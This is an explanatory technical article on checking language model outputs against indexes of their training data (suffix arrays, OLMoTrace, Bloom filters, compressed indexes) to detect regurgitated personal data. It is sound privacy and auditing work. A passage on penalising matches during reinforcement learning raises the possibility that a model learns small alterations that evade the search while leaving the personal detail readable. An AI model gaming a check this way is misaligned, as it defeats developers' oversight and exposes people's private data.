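# Checking language model outputs against indexes of their training data to detect copied personal data

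## What a lookup in the training data can and cannot establish

Developers train large language models on enormous collections of text, much of it from the public web, which include real people's email addresses, phone numbers and postal addresses. A model sometimes outputs one of these details exactly as it appeared in the training text. A developer who holds the text can check for this by indexing it once and looking up each output in the index, but a match can have several causes.

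In an invented example, a user asks an assistant to help write to Ilse Marwick, a curator at the Harrowgate Botanical Trust, and the assistant's draft begins with the address ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example. The developer searches the training data and finds the same address on an old staff page. Four explanations fit this result.

The obvious explanation is that the model memorized the address from the staff page during training and reproduced it for a user who did not already have it.

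The address may also have come from the conversation itself. The user may have pasted an earlier email into the prompt, or the assistant may have opened a document or run a web search that returned the address. This is called in-context personal data, and repeating it is often what the user wants. A lookup can still find a match, because the address is in both the conversation and the training data. In *The Files are in the Computer*, an essay on memorisation for lawyers, Cooper and Grimmelmann (2024) asked ChatGPT to repeat a line from the opening of a *Star Trek* series, then a parody of it about spices and a diner that they had written themselves. ChatGPT repeated both equally well, so its repetition of the real line was not evidence about its training. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) ran the same test on OLMo 2, an open model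 from the Allen Institute for AI, using 3,000 passages from its training data and 3,000 from outside it, and found equal success rates for the two sets.

A third possibility is that the assistant guessed the address from a naming pattern. It had Marwick's name and employer, and many organisations form email addresses from first name, full stop and surname. Such details in a prompt are cues, and Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* that strong cues let models reconstruct even addresses absent from their training data.

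Finally, the model may have invented a string that matches by chance. This is very unlikely for a full email address with an unusual username, but more likely for a phone number. *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models* (Subramani, Ghate and Diab, 2026) reports that detectors run over the Pile, an open training corpus of 383 billion tokens, flagged about 1.28 million strings in the form of a US phone number. Ten digits allow ten billion combinations, so a random number would match one of those strings roughly once in 7,800 tries, or less often if many of them repeat. Across millions of conversations, even matches this rare would be expected. Models also do not pick digits at random, and a preference for familiar area codes or placeholder numbers would presumably raise the rate.

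### Memorisation, regurgitation and the index

Personal data, often called personally identifiable information (PII) in the United States, is information that identifies a person. Subramani and colleagues concentrate on email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses because these can often single out one individual. Such strings also suit a text search because they vary little in form; an email address, for example, has one correct spelling. A sentence that reveals someone's illness is personal data too, but it is harder to find with a text search because it can be worded in many ways.

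A language model handles text in tokens, which are often short words or fragments of longer ones, and an email address usually takes several. At each step, the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, determine a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A decoding rule picks one token, and the process repeats with that token added. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, illustrate this with a prompt that breaks off inside a name, "Mr. and Mrs. Durs". Llama 3.1 70B, an openly released model from Meta, gives very high probability to the token that completes "Dursley", then to the next token of the first Harry Potter book, and so on. Given a short snippet from the opening, the model generated a near-exact copy of all 304 pages.

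That is memorisation, a property of a model that can produce a training string because its training included that string. How much a model memorises varies sharply from one text to another. Lemley and Cooper applied a similar procedure to *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey that was also in Llama's training data, and got plausible prose that did not follow the book. A text's presence in the training data therefore does not imply that the model memorised it. A failed attempt to extract the text does not rule out memorisation either, because another prompt might succeed. Researchers cannot yet read memorised strings directly from a model's weights, so they study memorisation through its outputs.

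Regurgitation occurs when a model outputs a passage or string that appears word for word in its training data. Cooper and Grimmelmann define the term slightly more broadly to include near-exact copies, but they exclude text the model merely repeats from the prompt. They reserve "extraction" for cases in which a user sets out to obtain the copy. Most experiments measure extraction because researchers can run it on demand. How often models regurgitate in ordinary use is poorly understood, according to Lemley and Cooper.

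An n-gram is a run of n consecutive tokens, or of n characters in some systems. A ten-token output, for example, contains three 8-grams. A corpus index is a data structure that a developer builds once from the training text and can then use to look up any string without scanning the whole collection. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that uses such an index to search 4.6 trillion tokens within seconds.

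### Three claims that rest on a match

A report that an output "matched the training data" can support three claims, each of which needs different evidence: that the string was in the training data, that the model produced it because it was there, and that producing it harmed someone's privacy.

For the first claim, the lookup provides ground truth, because searching the corpus shows directly whether the string is there, without a classifier's error rate. A researcher without access to the corpus can attempt membership inference, which estimates from the model's confidence in a passage whether that passage was part of its training, but these estimates are poor. Luo and colleagues tried eight such methods on passages containing email addresses, and the results clustered between 0.50 and 0.60 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

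A pattern detector recognises the form of an email address or phone number but cannot show where it came from. It can also mistake other strings for personal data. Subramani and colleagues give the example of 2147483647, a constant common in computer code, which looks like a phone number because 214 is a Dallas area code.

Even on the first claim, a lookup is only as reliable as its index. The index must cover every stage of training, including the smaller datasets that developers add after the main run. A negative result rules out only the exact string. If the staff page had written "ilse.marwick [at] harrowgate.example", a search for the normal form would find nothing, although the training data contained the address in another form. Cooper and colleagues call exact membership "brittle" for this reason and treat near-duplicates as part of the training data.

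The second claim is about cause, and a match is only evidence for it. Liu and colleagues warn users of their tool not to treat the documents it retrieves as causes of the output. The strength of the evidence depends largely on how predictable the string was, which Cooper and colleagues found a way to measure. They took 5,000 passages from Wikipedia entries that predate the end of OLMo 2's training data and 5,000 from entries dated the following year, gave the model 50 tokens of each, and checked whether its continuation was word for word correct. With continuations of ten tokens, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages and 1.84% of the later ones, which it could not have memorised, so prediction alone could explain about a quarter of the apparent copying. With continuations of 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% and 0.04%, and the single match behind the lower figure turned out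 to be text from the training data.

Long matches are therefore strong evidence of memorisation and short ones are weak evidence, which is a problem for personal data because email addresses and phone numbers are short. The Wikipedia figures do not carry over directly, because ten tokens of encyclopaedia prose are fairly predictable and a username with arbitrary digits is much less so. A match on such a username deserves more weight than its length suggests, while a match on Marwick's address deserves less because the address is built from her name.

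*Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes recitation of text that occurs many times in the corpus, reconstruction of text that follows a predictable pattern, and recollection of text that is neither frequent nor predictable. A match is most informative about a particular training document in cases of recollection. An address that follows the standard pattern looks like reconstruction even when a staff page listing it is in the index.

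Some researchers deal with the ambiguity by discarding doubtful matches. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) recomputes its scores under successively stricter rules. It first counts only matches of at least 50 tokens, to rule out chance. It then also excludes anything that isn't natural language, to rule out code and boilerplate, and finally any text whose first 50 tokens occur ten or more times in the training data, to rule out heavy duplication. A phone number is too short to pass the first rule unless it is part of a longer copied passage, so when investigating a match, it can help to look at the text around the personal detail. If the assistant had also reproduced two paragraphs of the staff page, the evidence of copying would be much stronger than the address alone. The most direct way to test whether the training text caused the output is to retrain the model without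 that text, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

No search of the corpus can establish the third claim, harm. Some matches don't involve an individual. When Luo and colleagues prompted models for email addresses without naming anyone, the outputs often included generic ones beginning with "info@" or "service@". Other matches involve details that people have published so that strangers can reach them. Similarly, in copyright, Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a model may regurgitate an alphabetical list of the fifty US states without infringing anything.

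People can also be harmed when nobody has established a match. In *Klepetalniki razkrivajo zasebne telefonske številke*, a Slovenian version of her reporting for MIT Technology Review, the journalist Eileen Guo describes a software engineer in Israel who received a WhatsApp message from a stranger seeking help with a payment app. Google's assistant Gemini had given the stranger the engineer's private number as the payment company's helpline. The engineer did not work for the company, which had no WhatsApp support. Experts told Guo that such incidents most probably stem from personal data in the training text, but that the exact mechanism is hard to determine. A lookup in Google's training data could narrow the possibilities, but it would not change the fact that a stranger had received the engineer's number.

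### From a check to a training signal

Developers can run a lookup on past outputs, as an audit, or on a new output before it reaches the user, as a filter. A more ambitious idea is to use lookups during training. *ParaPO* (2025), a paper on training models to reproduce less of their training text, treats output filters as temporary safeguards that leave the underlying cause in place.

Developers could use a corpus lookup in reinforcement learning, which they commonly apply after a model has learned to predict text. The model generates outputs for a prompt, a scoring procedure gives each one a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that outputs with higher rewards become more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. The reward may come from a second model that estimates what people would prefer, or from a program that checks a fact, such as whether code passes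 its tests. With a corpus lookup, a program would check whether an output contains personal data found in the index, and the developer would subtract a penalty from the reward if it does. This training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a high reward, including behaviour the developer did not intend. A penalty on every match would lower the reward even when the assistant repeats an address the user has just pasted in, or correctly infers a colleague's address from the company's usual format.

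Whether lookups are worth using, as a check or as a penalty, depends on three things. The first is how much computing and storage it takes to index trillions of tokens and query the index for every output. The second is how much copied personal data an exact search misses because the model changed a space, a digit or a format. The third is whether a penalty on matches would reduce copying from the training data, or teach the model to make small changes that evade the search but leave the personal detail readable.

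## Exact search over trillions of tokens: suffix arrays, infini-gram and OLMoTrace

The simplest way to look up a string is to read through the training text until it turns up. OLMo 2's training data is 4.6 trillion tokens, or about 9 terabytes at two bytes per token, so reading all of it at a gigabyte per second would take more than two and a half hours. A suffix array lists every position in the text, sorted by the text that starts there, which reduces a search to a few dozen short reads. But it requires several times as much disk space, and the developer has to run a long sort once for each corpus.

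### A suffix array for one sentence

Suppose the whole corpus is one invented line from a garden newsletter: "for the seed list write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example before the fair". If the address counts as one word, the line has ten words. It also has ten suffixes, because a suffix is the text from any given position through to the end. The suffix at position 1 is the whole line, and the suffix at position 10 is the single word "fair". Alphabetical sorting puts them in this order:

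| Rank | Position | Text from that position |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | before the fair |
| 2 | 10 | fair |
| 3 | 1 | for the seed list … |
| 4 | 7 | ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example before … |
| 5 | 4 | list write to … |
| 6 | 3 | seed list write … |
| 7 | 9 | the fair |
| 8 | 2 | the seed list … |
| 9 | 6 | to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example … |
| 10 | 5 | write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example … |

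The suffix array is the column of positions: 8, 10, 1, 7, 4, 3, 9, 2, 6, 5. It contains no text, so to compare an entry with a search string, a program reads the original line starting at that position.

To find Marwick's address, the program starts near the middle, at rank 5, and reads "list". The address begins with "i", so it must come earlier, which rules out ranks 5 to 10. The middle of the remaining entries is rank 2, "fair", and the address comes after that. Rank 3, "for", is also too early. That leaves rank 4, which points to position 7, where the program finds the address. The search took four comparisons. Each comparison halves the entries left to search, so a text twice as long needs only one more comparison, and a text of a trillion tokens needs about 40.

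Sorting also makes counting fast, because suffixes that begin with the same string are always next to each other. The word "the" occurs twice in the line, and its two entries are at ranks 7 and 8. However often a string occurs, the program counts it by finding the two ends of its block and subtracting. If a string is absent, the search ends where it would have been. A search for ilse.moore@harrowgate.example would end between ranks 4 and 5, with a count of zero.

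### The same list for trillions of tokens

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to four open corpora totalling about 5 trillion tokens. Its search engine, also called infini-gram, tokenizes the text and stores each token as a two-byte number, which allows a vocabulary of up to 65,536 tokens. It sorts the suffixes by these numbers instead of alphabetically, but the search works the same way. Each entry in the suffix array takes five bytes, enough to point to any place in about a terabyte of text. The text and suffix array together therefore take seven bytes per token, 3.5 times as much as the tokenized text alone.

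The index for RedPajama, an open corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, takes up about 10 TB. Building it took about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores and a terabyte of memory. An older approach stores a table of every n-gram and its count. For a corpus of this size, a table of all the 5-grams would take up 28 TB and could not answer queries for longer strings. A suffix array handles strings of any length, which matters for email addresses because many are longer than five tokens.

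Sorting is only practical if the text fits in memory, so infini-gram splits a large corpus into shards of at most 500 billion tokens, each with its own suffix array. A query runs on every shard, and the engine adds up the counts. This also lets a developer add new fine-tuning data as a small separate index, without repeating the whole sort. If the developer later removes documents from the corpus, they can index just those documents and subtract their counts.

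Searches run from solid-state disks and need no graphics processors. On an eight-core machine, counting a ten-token string in RedPajama took 18 milliseconds on average, and counting a thousand-token string took 19 milliseconds. The string's length hardly matters because the computer fetches text in blocks of about 4,000 bytes, and comparing strings within a block is much faster than fetching it.

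Waiting for the disk takes up most of the search time. In the blog post *Navigating the Ocean of LLM (Pre-)Training Data*, infini-gram's main developer estimates that one search takes about 80 reads. Each of the roughly 40 halvings needs one read for the suffix array entry and another for the text it points to. The reads must happen one after another because each comparison determines where the next read goes. Infini-gram can shorten the wait by preloading the entries that the next few steps might need. This makes a single query about five times faster but adds reads, so it stops helping when many queries compete for the same disk.

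Storage cost sets a practical limit on the size of an index. The blog post estimates that storing a suffix-array index of all of Common Crawl, the public web archive that most training sets draw from, would cost $560,000 a month in the cloud. This expense led the group to develop a compressed index.

### How OLMoTrace finds the copied parts of a response

Infini-gram needs a search string, but a developer looking at a long response may not know which part to search for. In their OLMoTrace paper, Liu and colleagues describe a system that takes a finished response and finds the matching parts automatically in five steps.

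1. OLMoTrace finds the maximal matching spans, which are stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data and are not part of a longer such stretch. A span may not contain a full stop or line break except at its end, and it may not start or finish partway through a word.
2. It keeps only the most distinctive spans. For each span, it multiplies together the individual tokens' shares of the training data, so a long span or one with rare tokens gets a small product. It keeps the spans with the smallest products, up to a number equal to 5% of the response's length in tokens.
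3. For each remaining span, it retrieves up to ten passages from training documents that contain it. If there are more than ten, it picks ten at random.
4. It merges overlapping spans into a single highlight, and passages from the same document into a single entry.
5. It ranks the documents by BM25, a standard search-engine score that is higher when a document shares more words, particularly unusual ones, with the prompt and response. Stronger colours mark the more relevant documents.

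The first step takes most of the computing. A response of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 possible spans, and looking them all up would take 97 million disk reads, or about 20 minutes, according to the blog post. An earlier method from the same developer skipped any span that contained a shorter span already known to be missing from the corpus, since the longer one must be missing too. That reduced the work to about 900 queries, but they had to run in sequence and took 18 seconds. OLMoTrace needs only one search for each token in the response, and the searches can run in parallel.

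OLMoTrace finds the longest match from each position in the response by running FIND, infini-gram's basic search operation, on all the text from that position to the end. FIND returns the block of the suffix array that matches a search string. The training data will almost never contain all of that text, so the search usually fails, but it still ends at the place in the array where the text would have been. Because the array is sorted, an entry that shares the longest opening with the text is always just before or just after that place. OLMoTrace compares the text with both entries, and the longer overlap is the longest match from that position.

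Suppose a model trained on the newsletter line responds "write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example after the seed fair". The full response would fall between ranks 9 and 10 in the table. Rank 9 begins with "to", so it shares no opening words with the response. Rank 10 shares "write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example" but continues with "before" where the response has "after". The longest match from the first word is three words long, and one search was enough to find it. From the fifth word, the remaining text is "the seed fair", which falls between "the fair" at rank 7 and "the seed list" at rank 8. It shares one opening word with rank 7 and two with rank 8, so the longest match from the fifth word is "the seed".

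OLMoTrace then removes matches that lie inside longer ones. It goes through the matches from left to right and keeps one only if it ends later than every match before it. In the example, the matches that start at "to" and at the address both end where the first match ends, so it discards them. This leaves three maximal spans: "write to ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example", "the seed" and "fair". If the corpus is sharded, OLMoTrace runs each search on every shard and takes the longest match.

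### The cost of tracing a response

Liu and colleagues ran the system on a rented machine with 64 virtual CPUs, 256 GB of memory and 40 TB of solid-state disk. At seven bytes per token, an index of 4.6 trillion tokens takes about 32 TB, so it fits on the disks but not in memory. They tested the system on 98 conversations from the Allen Institute's internal use of its models, with responses averaging 458 tokens. The first three steps took an average of 4.46 seconds per response.

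The number of disk reads explains most of that time. For each token in the response, a search takes about 40 halvings with two reads each, and it has to run on all 12 shards of the index:

40 steps × 2 reads × 12 shards = 960 reads per output token

OLMoTrace runs a second search at each position to locate every copy of the match, but this mostly reuses data from the first, so the calculation leaves it out. The disks allow 80,000 reads per second. A 100-token response needs 96,000 reads, which takes about 1.2 seconds. The average test response needs about 440,000 reads, which should take 5.5 seconds, but the measured time was a little shorter. One likely reason is that every search begins with the same few entries near the middle of each suffix array, which stay in memory after the first read.

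At 960 reads per token, one such machine can trace about 83 output tokens per second. Extra processors would not help because the disks are the bottleneck. That rate is enough for OLMoTrace, which runs only when a user clicks a button. Tracing every response from a heavily used assistant would require many copies of the index on separate disks, and a training run that scored millions of outputs would face the same limit.

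### How the display rules treat personal data

OLMoTrace's rules are meant to show readers interesting matches on an uncluttered screen. According to the blog post, spans that crossed sentence boundaries or stopped mid-word looked strange to users. Several of these rules cause problems for anyone looking for personal data.

The rule about full stops can break up an email address. If the tokeniser, which divides text into tokens, makes each full stop a separate token, no span can contain the whole address ilse.marwick@harrowgate.example. At best, OLMoTrace would find "ilse.", "marwick@harrowgate." and "example" separately, and the rule against partial words might remove some of those. The pieces could also come from three unrelated documents, so a user could not tell whether the training data contained the address. An IP address such as 192.0.2.17 would break into four pieces, and a postal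 address written over several lines would break at each line ending.

The 5% limit can then remove what remains. A 458-token response keeps 23 spans, and a 20-token reply that mostly states an address keeps one. The fairly rare tokens in personal details raise their ranking, but their short length lowers it. Suppose each token in an ordinary phrase makes up a thousandth of the training data, and each token in an address is twenty times rarer. The token frequencies in a 12-token phrase then multiply to 10⁻³⁶, and those in an 8-token address to about 4 × 10⁻³⁵, so the phrase counts as more distinctive even though it reveals nothing private. An address that had already lost some tokens to the full-stop rule would rank even lower. Liu's (2025) doctoral dissertation, *Navigating the Ocean of Language Model Training Data*, reports that the selected spans average 10.4 tokens.

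Merging can also cause the opposite error, highlighting a detail that the training data does not contain. Suppose a model invents the London number 020 7946 0143. One training document might contain "020 7946" and another "7946 0143". If both spans pass the filter, OLMoTrace merges them because they overlap, and highlights the whole number. *Going beyond open data*, the April 2025 post in which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the tool, states that a highlighted span may not appear in full in any one document.

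An early version of OLMoTrace also discarded any span that occurred more than ten times in the training data. This rule would have hidden the most repeated addresses, and the developers dropped it because it left the results incomplete. No version described in the paper excludes text that the model repeated from the prompt, so OLMoTrace could still highlight an address that the user pasted in.

### Looking up a candidate string directly

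A developer who only wants to find personal data can avoid these rules by searching for it directly. A pattern detector picks out candidate strings in the response, and infini-gram then counts how often each exact string occurs in the corpus. The count covers the whole string, including any full stops, and the string is not ranked against other spans for display.

A direct search also needs far fewer disk reads. Searching for one candidate string takes about 960 reads across OLMoTrace's 12 shards, compared with 440,000 for tracing an average response. If each response contained one candidate, the same disks could check about 83 responses per second instead of tracing one every five and a half seconds.

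A model is more likely to recite an address that occurs 400 times in the corpus than one that occurs once on an old staff page. According to infini-gram's *API Endpoint*, the documentation for its public search service, a user who has a count can then retrieve the matching documents and see the text around each occurrence. The service can also search for two strings close together, by default within 100 tokens of each other. If a phone number occurs near Marwick's name in the corpus, the model may have learned them together, but if it occurs only in a list of spare parts, the match is probably a coincidence. Counts for these paired searches can be approximate, because the service examines only a sample of documents when one of the strings has more than 50,000 matches. A common name could pass that limit, though a full phone number rarely would.

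Direct searches can also miss text that is in the corpus, because infini-gram finds a string only where its token boundaries match those in the query. In the documentation's example, a search for "a" counts a token made up of a space and the letter, and ignores every "a" inside a word. An address that follows a space on one page may follow a colon or bracket on another, where the tokeniser can divide its first few letters differently. A search for the first form could then return zero even though the corpus contains the address. The service also accepts lists of token numbers instead of text, so a developer can search for several versions and add up the counts.

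A direct search also misses any personal detail that the detector misses, and it doesn't check the surrounding sentences. A developer could check them by running the first step of OLMoTrace without its punctuation rules and reporting any long span that includes a detected personal detail. This would take more computation than a direct search, so it makes more sense for responses in which a direct search has already found a match.

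### Why a matching document may not be the source

Liu and colleagues warn against treating retrieved documents as causes of a response or as citations that support it. They chose text matching partly because it is computationally feasible for trillions of tokens. Influence functions are more direct, using the model's gradients to estimate how much each training example contributed to an output, but they require too much computation at that scale. OLMoTrace instead assumes that training text with the same wording is likely to have had some influence.

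That assumption is weakest for common phrases. In the blog post's example, a model writes "Celine Dion has been involved in philanthropy", and the training data may well contain "has been involved in philanthropy" in an article about somebody else. Ranking the documents by relevance only partly solves this problem. When the developers had OpenAI's GPT-4o grade the five highest-ranked documents for each test conversation, it rated 55.1% of them relevant to the prompt and response. In an earlier round, its scores had broadly agreed with a human expert's. A highlighted sentence about Marwick may therefore lead to a page about another curator.

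Ai2's publicity sometimes claims more than the paper does. *Olmo 3*, Ai2's November 2025 announcement of its newer models, says that OlmoTrace (the later spelling) lets users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". A match alone cannot show why a model produced an output, but it can help a developer decide where to look. In its launch post, Ai2 describes a 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model that gave its knowledge cutoff as August 2023, although its main training data ended in December 2022. OLMoTrace found the August date in examples from post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions. Ai2 then removed statements about knowledge cutoffs from the post-training data of its 32-billion-parameter model.

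The causal explanation is plausible here because the date was specific and false, and the matching examples were the kind that teach a model to answer questions about itself. Post-training datasets make up only 1.6 billion of the 4.6 trillion tokens in the 32-billion-parameter model's training data, or less than 0.04%. A developer who indexed only the main web text would have missed examples like these, and would also miss an employee's phone number in a set of sample conversations.

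### Models and corpora covered in 2026

When OLMoTrace launched in April 2025, it covered three Ai2 models: the 32-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2, and the smaller OLMoE. Ai2 has since extended it to Olmo 3, which users can trace in the Playground, Ai2's public chat site. Any other company could run OLMoTrace on its own models, because the code is open source and the system needs only the training data.

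Infini-gram's public service is separate and allows direct searches. It had answered more than 700 million queries by July 2025, according to the blog post. In June 2026, its documentation listed these main indexes, along with a few small samples:

| Index | Tokens | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 32B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | one model's full training data |
| OLMo 2 13B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | one model's full training data |
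| OLMoE 1B-7B Instruct | 4.61 trillion | one model's full training data |
| OLMo-mix-1124 | 4.58 trillion | the main training text that these three models share |
| DCLM-baseline | 4.34 trillion | open corpus |
| Dolma 1.7 | 2.60 trillion | open corpus |
| RedPajama | 1.39 trillion | open corpus |
| The Pile (training part) | 383 billion | open corpus |
| C4 (training part) | 198 billion | open corpus |

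Only the first three indexes cover everything from a model's main training run to its post-training. For a model trained partly on one of the open corpora, a match shows that the string was available in that part of its data, but a count of zero doesn't rule out the string appearing in the rest. Infini-gram mini, a compressed variant of the engine, covers web pages that Common Crawl collected in 2025. Its *API Endpoint* page lists 9 terabytes of text for the July crawl alone. These crawls are an even less reliable record of what any particular model was trained on, because developers filter web pages heavily before training.

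The June 2026 list had no index for Olmo 3, so outside researchers could not use the public service to count how often an address occurs in that model's training data. They could still trace an Olmo 3 response in the Playground, subject to the display rules. Ai2 publishes the data, so researchers could also build their own index. The main training mix is 5.9 trillion tokens, and at seven bytes per token its index would take about 41 TB, slightly more than all the disk space on OLMoTrace's original machine.

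## Bloom filters, compressed indexes and the risk of keeping a searchable copy

A developer who cannot spare tens of terabytes of disk space for a suffix-array index has two smaller alternatives. A Bloom filter discards the text and keeps only enough information to tell whether a given string was probably in it. A compressed index keeps the text in a packed form, which makes searches slower. The choice also affects how much personal data the developer holds in searchable form, and how hard it is to remove one person's details.

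### How a Bloom filter works

A Bloom filter, which Burton Bloom described in 1970, is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a string, a program puts it through several hash functions, which are calculations that turn a string into a random-looking number but always give the same number for the same string. Each number is a position in the row, and the program sets the bit there to 1. To look up a string, the program recalculates its positions and checks those bits. If any bit is 0, the string is certainly absent, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all the bits are 1, the string is probably present.

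Suppose a filter has 16 bits and three hash functions. Ilse Marwick's address sets bits 3, 7 and 12, and a colleague's address sets bits 7, 9 and 14. A lookup for ilse.moore@harrowgate.example gives positions 3, 8 and 12. Bit 8 is still 0, so that address isn't in the filter. A lookup for press@harrowgate.example gives positions 3, 9 and 14. Those bits are all 1, but the two stored addresses set them, so this match is a false positive.

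The false-positive rate depends on the number of bits (m), stored strings (n) and hash functions (k). After n strings, the chance that any particular bit is still 0 is about e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs k bits that are all 1:

false-positive rate ≈ (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

For the 16-bit example, the formula gives about 3%. Extra hash functions add more bits to check but also fill the row faster. The best compromise is k = 0.69 × m/n, which leaves half the bits at 1. Each check then works like a coin toss, and the error rate is 1 in 2^k. Solving for the space required gives a simple rule:

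bits per string ≈ 1.44 × log₂(1/error rate)

A Bloom filter with a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 requires ten hash functions and about 14.4 bits per string, however long the string is. Each further tenfold reduction in that rate adds 4.8 bits per string.

### Data Portraits: the Pile in 27 GB

In *Data Portraits*, Marone and Van Durme (2023) propose that developers publish Bloom filters of their training data so that outsiders can check whether a text was in it. To build their filter for the Pile, they divide the corpus into consecutive, non-overlapping blocks of 50 characters, called tiles, and store each tile as one string. To check a passage, the program looks up every 50-character window in it, including overlapping ones, because the original tile boundaries could fall anywhere in the passage.

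The filter takes up 27 GB, about 3% of the size of the text, and has a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000. Building it took about 12 hours on one machine with 40 processor cores and 140 GB of memory. Marone and Van Durme calculate that a rate of 1 in 100 would need 18 GB and 1 in 10,000 would need 36 GB, which matches the rule above. Lookups are fast because the whole filter fits in memory. Checking 136,000 short texts took 16.5 seconds.

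The length of 50 characters was chosen because strings that long are usually distinctive. In a large sample of the Pile, only about 1.6% of 50-character strings occurred elsewhere in the sample. The figure was 7.5% for 25 characters and 79% for 10.

A single match could be a false positive, so the program looks for chains of matches. If two matching windows start exactly 50 characters apart, they are probably neighbouring tiles from one document, and the program joins them into a 100-character match. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, two particular windows would both match falsely about once in a million times, and three about once in a billion. A chain does not prove that the tiles were adjacent in the corpus, and someone who knew the tile boundaries could construct a text that produced a false chain. False chains are very unlikely in ordinary text.

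Marone and Van Durme tested the filter on *New York Times* paragraphs published in August 2023, after the Pile was compiled. They found no chains, and isolated false matches occurred at a rate of about 7 in 10,000. Some of the isolated matches were real, such as the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center", which almost fills a window and also occurs in the Pile. The test set was small, at about 5,500 words including the Pile passages used for comparison, but the result agrees with the theory.

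### Why the tiles miss phone numbers

A copied passage can match only if it contains at least one whole tile. With 50-character tiles, the worst case is a passage that starts at the second character of a tile. Its first 49 characters belong to an incomplete tile, so it needs another 50 to contain a complete one. A copied string is therefore certain to match only if it has at least 99 characters, or 2w − 1 for tiles of width w.

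For a string of between 50 and 99 characters, a match depends on where the tile boundaries fell. A string of length N contains a whole tile with probability (N − w + 1)/w, which is 22% for 60 characters and 52% for 75. Below 50 characters, the probability is zero. Marwick's email address has 31 characters, and the London number 020 7946 0143 has 13 with its spaces. A model could output either one after seeing it thousands of times in training, and the filter would not detect it unless the model also copied the text around it.

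Even a match on a longer passage may not cover the personal detail, because the matching tile could contain only neighbouring words. Complete tiles are certain to cover every digit of the London number only if the copied passage extends at least 49 characters beyond it on each side, making the passage at least 111 characters long.

Narrower tiles would not solve the problem. Guaranteeing a match on a 13-character number would require tiles of seven characters, and strings that short recur so often that almost any sentence would match. Storing every overlapping 50-character window would make the filter up to 50 times larger, and the windows would still be longer than the number. Overlapping windows would also make the filter less private. Marone and Van Durme point out that an attacker who knew one stored window could guess the next character, check it, and continue until they had rebuilt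 the document. With separate tiles, the attacker would have to guess 50 characters at once.

### Storing only the personal data

A developer who wants to find personal data can run a pattern detector over the corpus and store only the strings it finds, each as a single item. The filter then has no tile boundaries, and a 13-character number takes up the same space as a 50-character tile. Detectors flag roughly 25.6 million such strings in the Pile. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the rule above gives:

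25.6 million × 14.4 bits ≈ 368 million bits ≈ 46 MB

This figure is calculated from the formula, not taken from a published measurement, and repeated strings would reduce it. If personal data is equally common in OLMo 2's training data, which is about 12 times larger, the filter would need about 550 MB, compared with 32 TB for a suffix-array index. The filter would fit in an ordinary laptop's memory and need no disk reads, so a developer could check every output of a busy assistant or a training run.

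An error rate of 1 in 1,000 is too high for phone numbers. Random phone numbers match the Pile only about once in 7,800 tries, so the filter's false matches would outnumber these coincidences by about eight to one. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 100,000 would increase the filter to about 77 MB, which is still small.

The developer could also use the filter as a first pass and confirm each match in a full index, which avoids almost all the slow searches. Because a Bloom filter never misses a stored string, this gives the same answers as searching the full index every time, as long as both hold the strings in the same form. The editor plugin for StarCoder, an open code-writing model, works in a similar way. It checks generated code against a tiled filter of StarCoder's training data, running on one rented machine with 32 GB of memory, and highlights any overlap. Users can then look for the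 source with other search tools.

With so few strings, a sorted list of 64-bit hashes may be a better choice than a Bloom filter. With one hash for each of the 25.6 million strings, the list would take about 205 MB and make practically no errors. The developer could also delete entries or attach a count and a document number to each one. But neither structure can find a personal detail that the detector missed or store the surrounding text that would help a developer judge whether a match came from copying.

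### A compressed index of the full text

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, describe a way to keep the full text searchable in less space than the text itself. Their system uses an FM-index, a structure common in genetics. Like a suffix array, it starts by sorting every suffix of the text, but it then stores mainly the character that comes before each suffix. If the whole corpus is the digits 470709, the sorted list is:

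| Rank | Suffix | Digit before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (end of text) | 9 |
| 2 | 0709 | 7 |
| 3 | 09 | 7 |
| 4 | 470709 | (start of text) |
| 5 | 70709 | 4 |
| 6 | 709 | 0 |
| 7 | 9 | 0 |

The index keeps the right-hand column and discards the middle one. A search works backwards from the last character. To count "707", the program starts with the suffixes that begin with 7, at ranks 5 and 6. The digits before them are 4 and 0, so "07" occurs once. The occurrences of each digit in the right-hand column are in the same order as the suffixes they begin. This 0 is the first 0 in the column, so it begins the first suffix that starts with 0, at rank 2. The digit before that suffix is 7, so "707" occurs once.

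Infini-gram mini compresses the column by giving common characters shorter codes. It also keeps every 32nd entry of the suffix array to locate matches in the text. Xu and colleagues indexed 45.6 TB of text, made up of the Pile, DCLM-baseline and three Common Crawl collections from early 2025. The index took up 20.1 TB, 44% of the size of the text, which they describe as 7% of the size of a standard suffix-array index. The saving over infini-gram is smaller, about fourfold, because infini-gram indexes tokens instead of characters. For DCLM-baseline's 4.34 trillion tokens, infini-gram needs about 30 TB at seven bytes per token, while the compressed index takes 7.5 TB.

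Building all the indexes took about 50 days on one machine with 128 virtual CPUs and 2 TB of memory. Xu and colleagues estimate that 75 such machines could have finished in 19 hours. Indexing the Pile alone took 1.3 days and produced a 0.59 TB index.

Searches are slower than with infini-gram and take longer for longer strings, because the program processes one character at a time. These are average times on disks with the same read rate as OLMoTrace's:

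| Task | The Pile | DCLM-baseline | January 2025 crawl |
|---|---|---|---|
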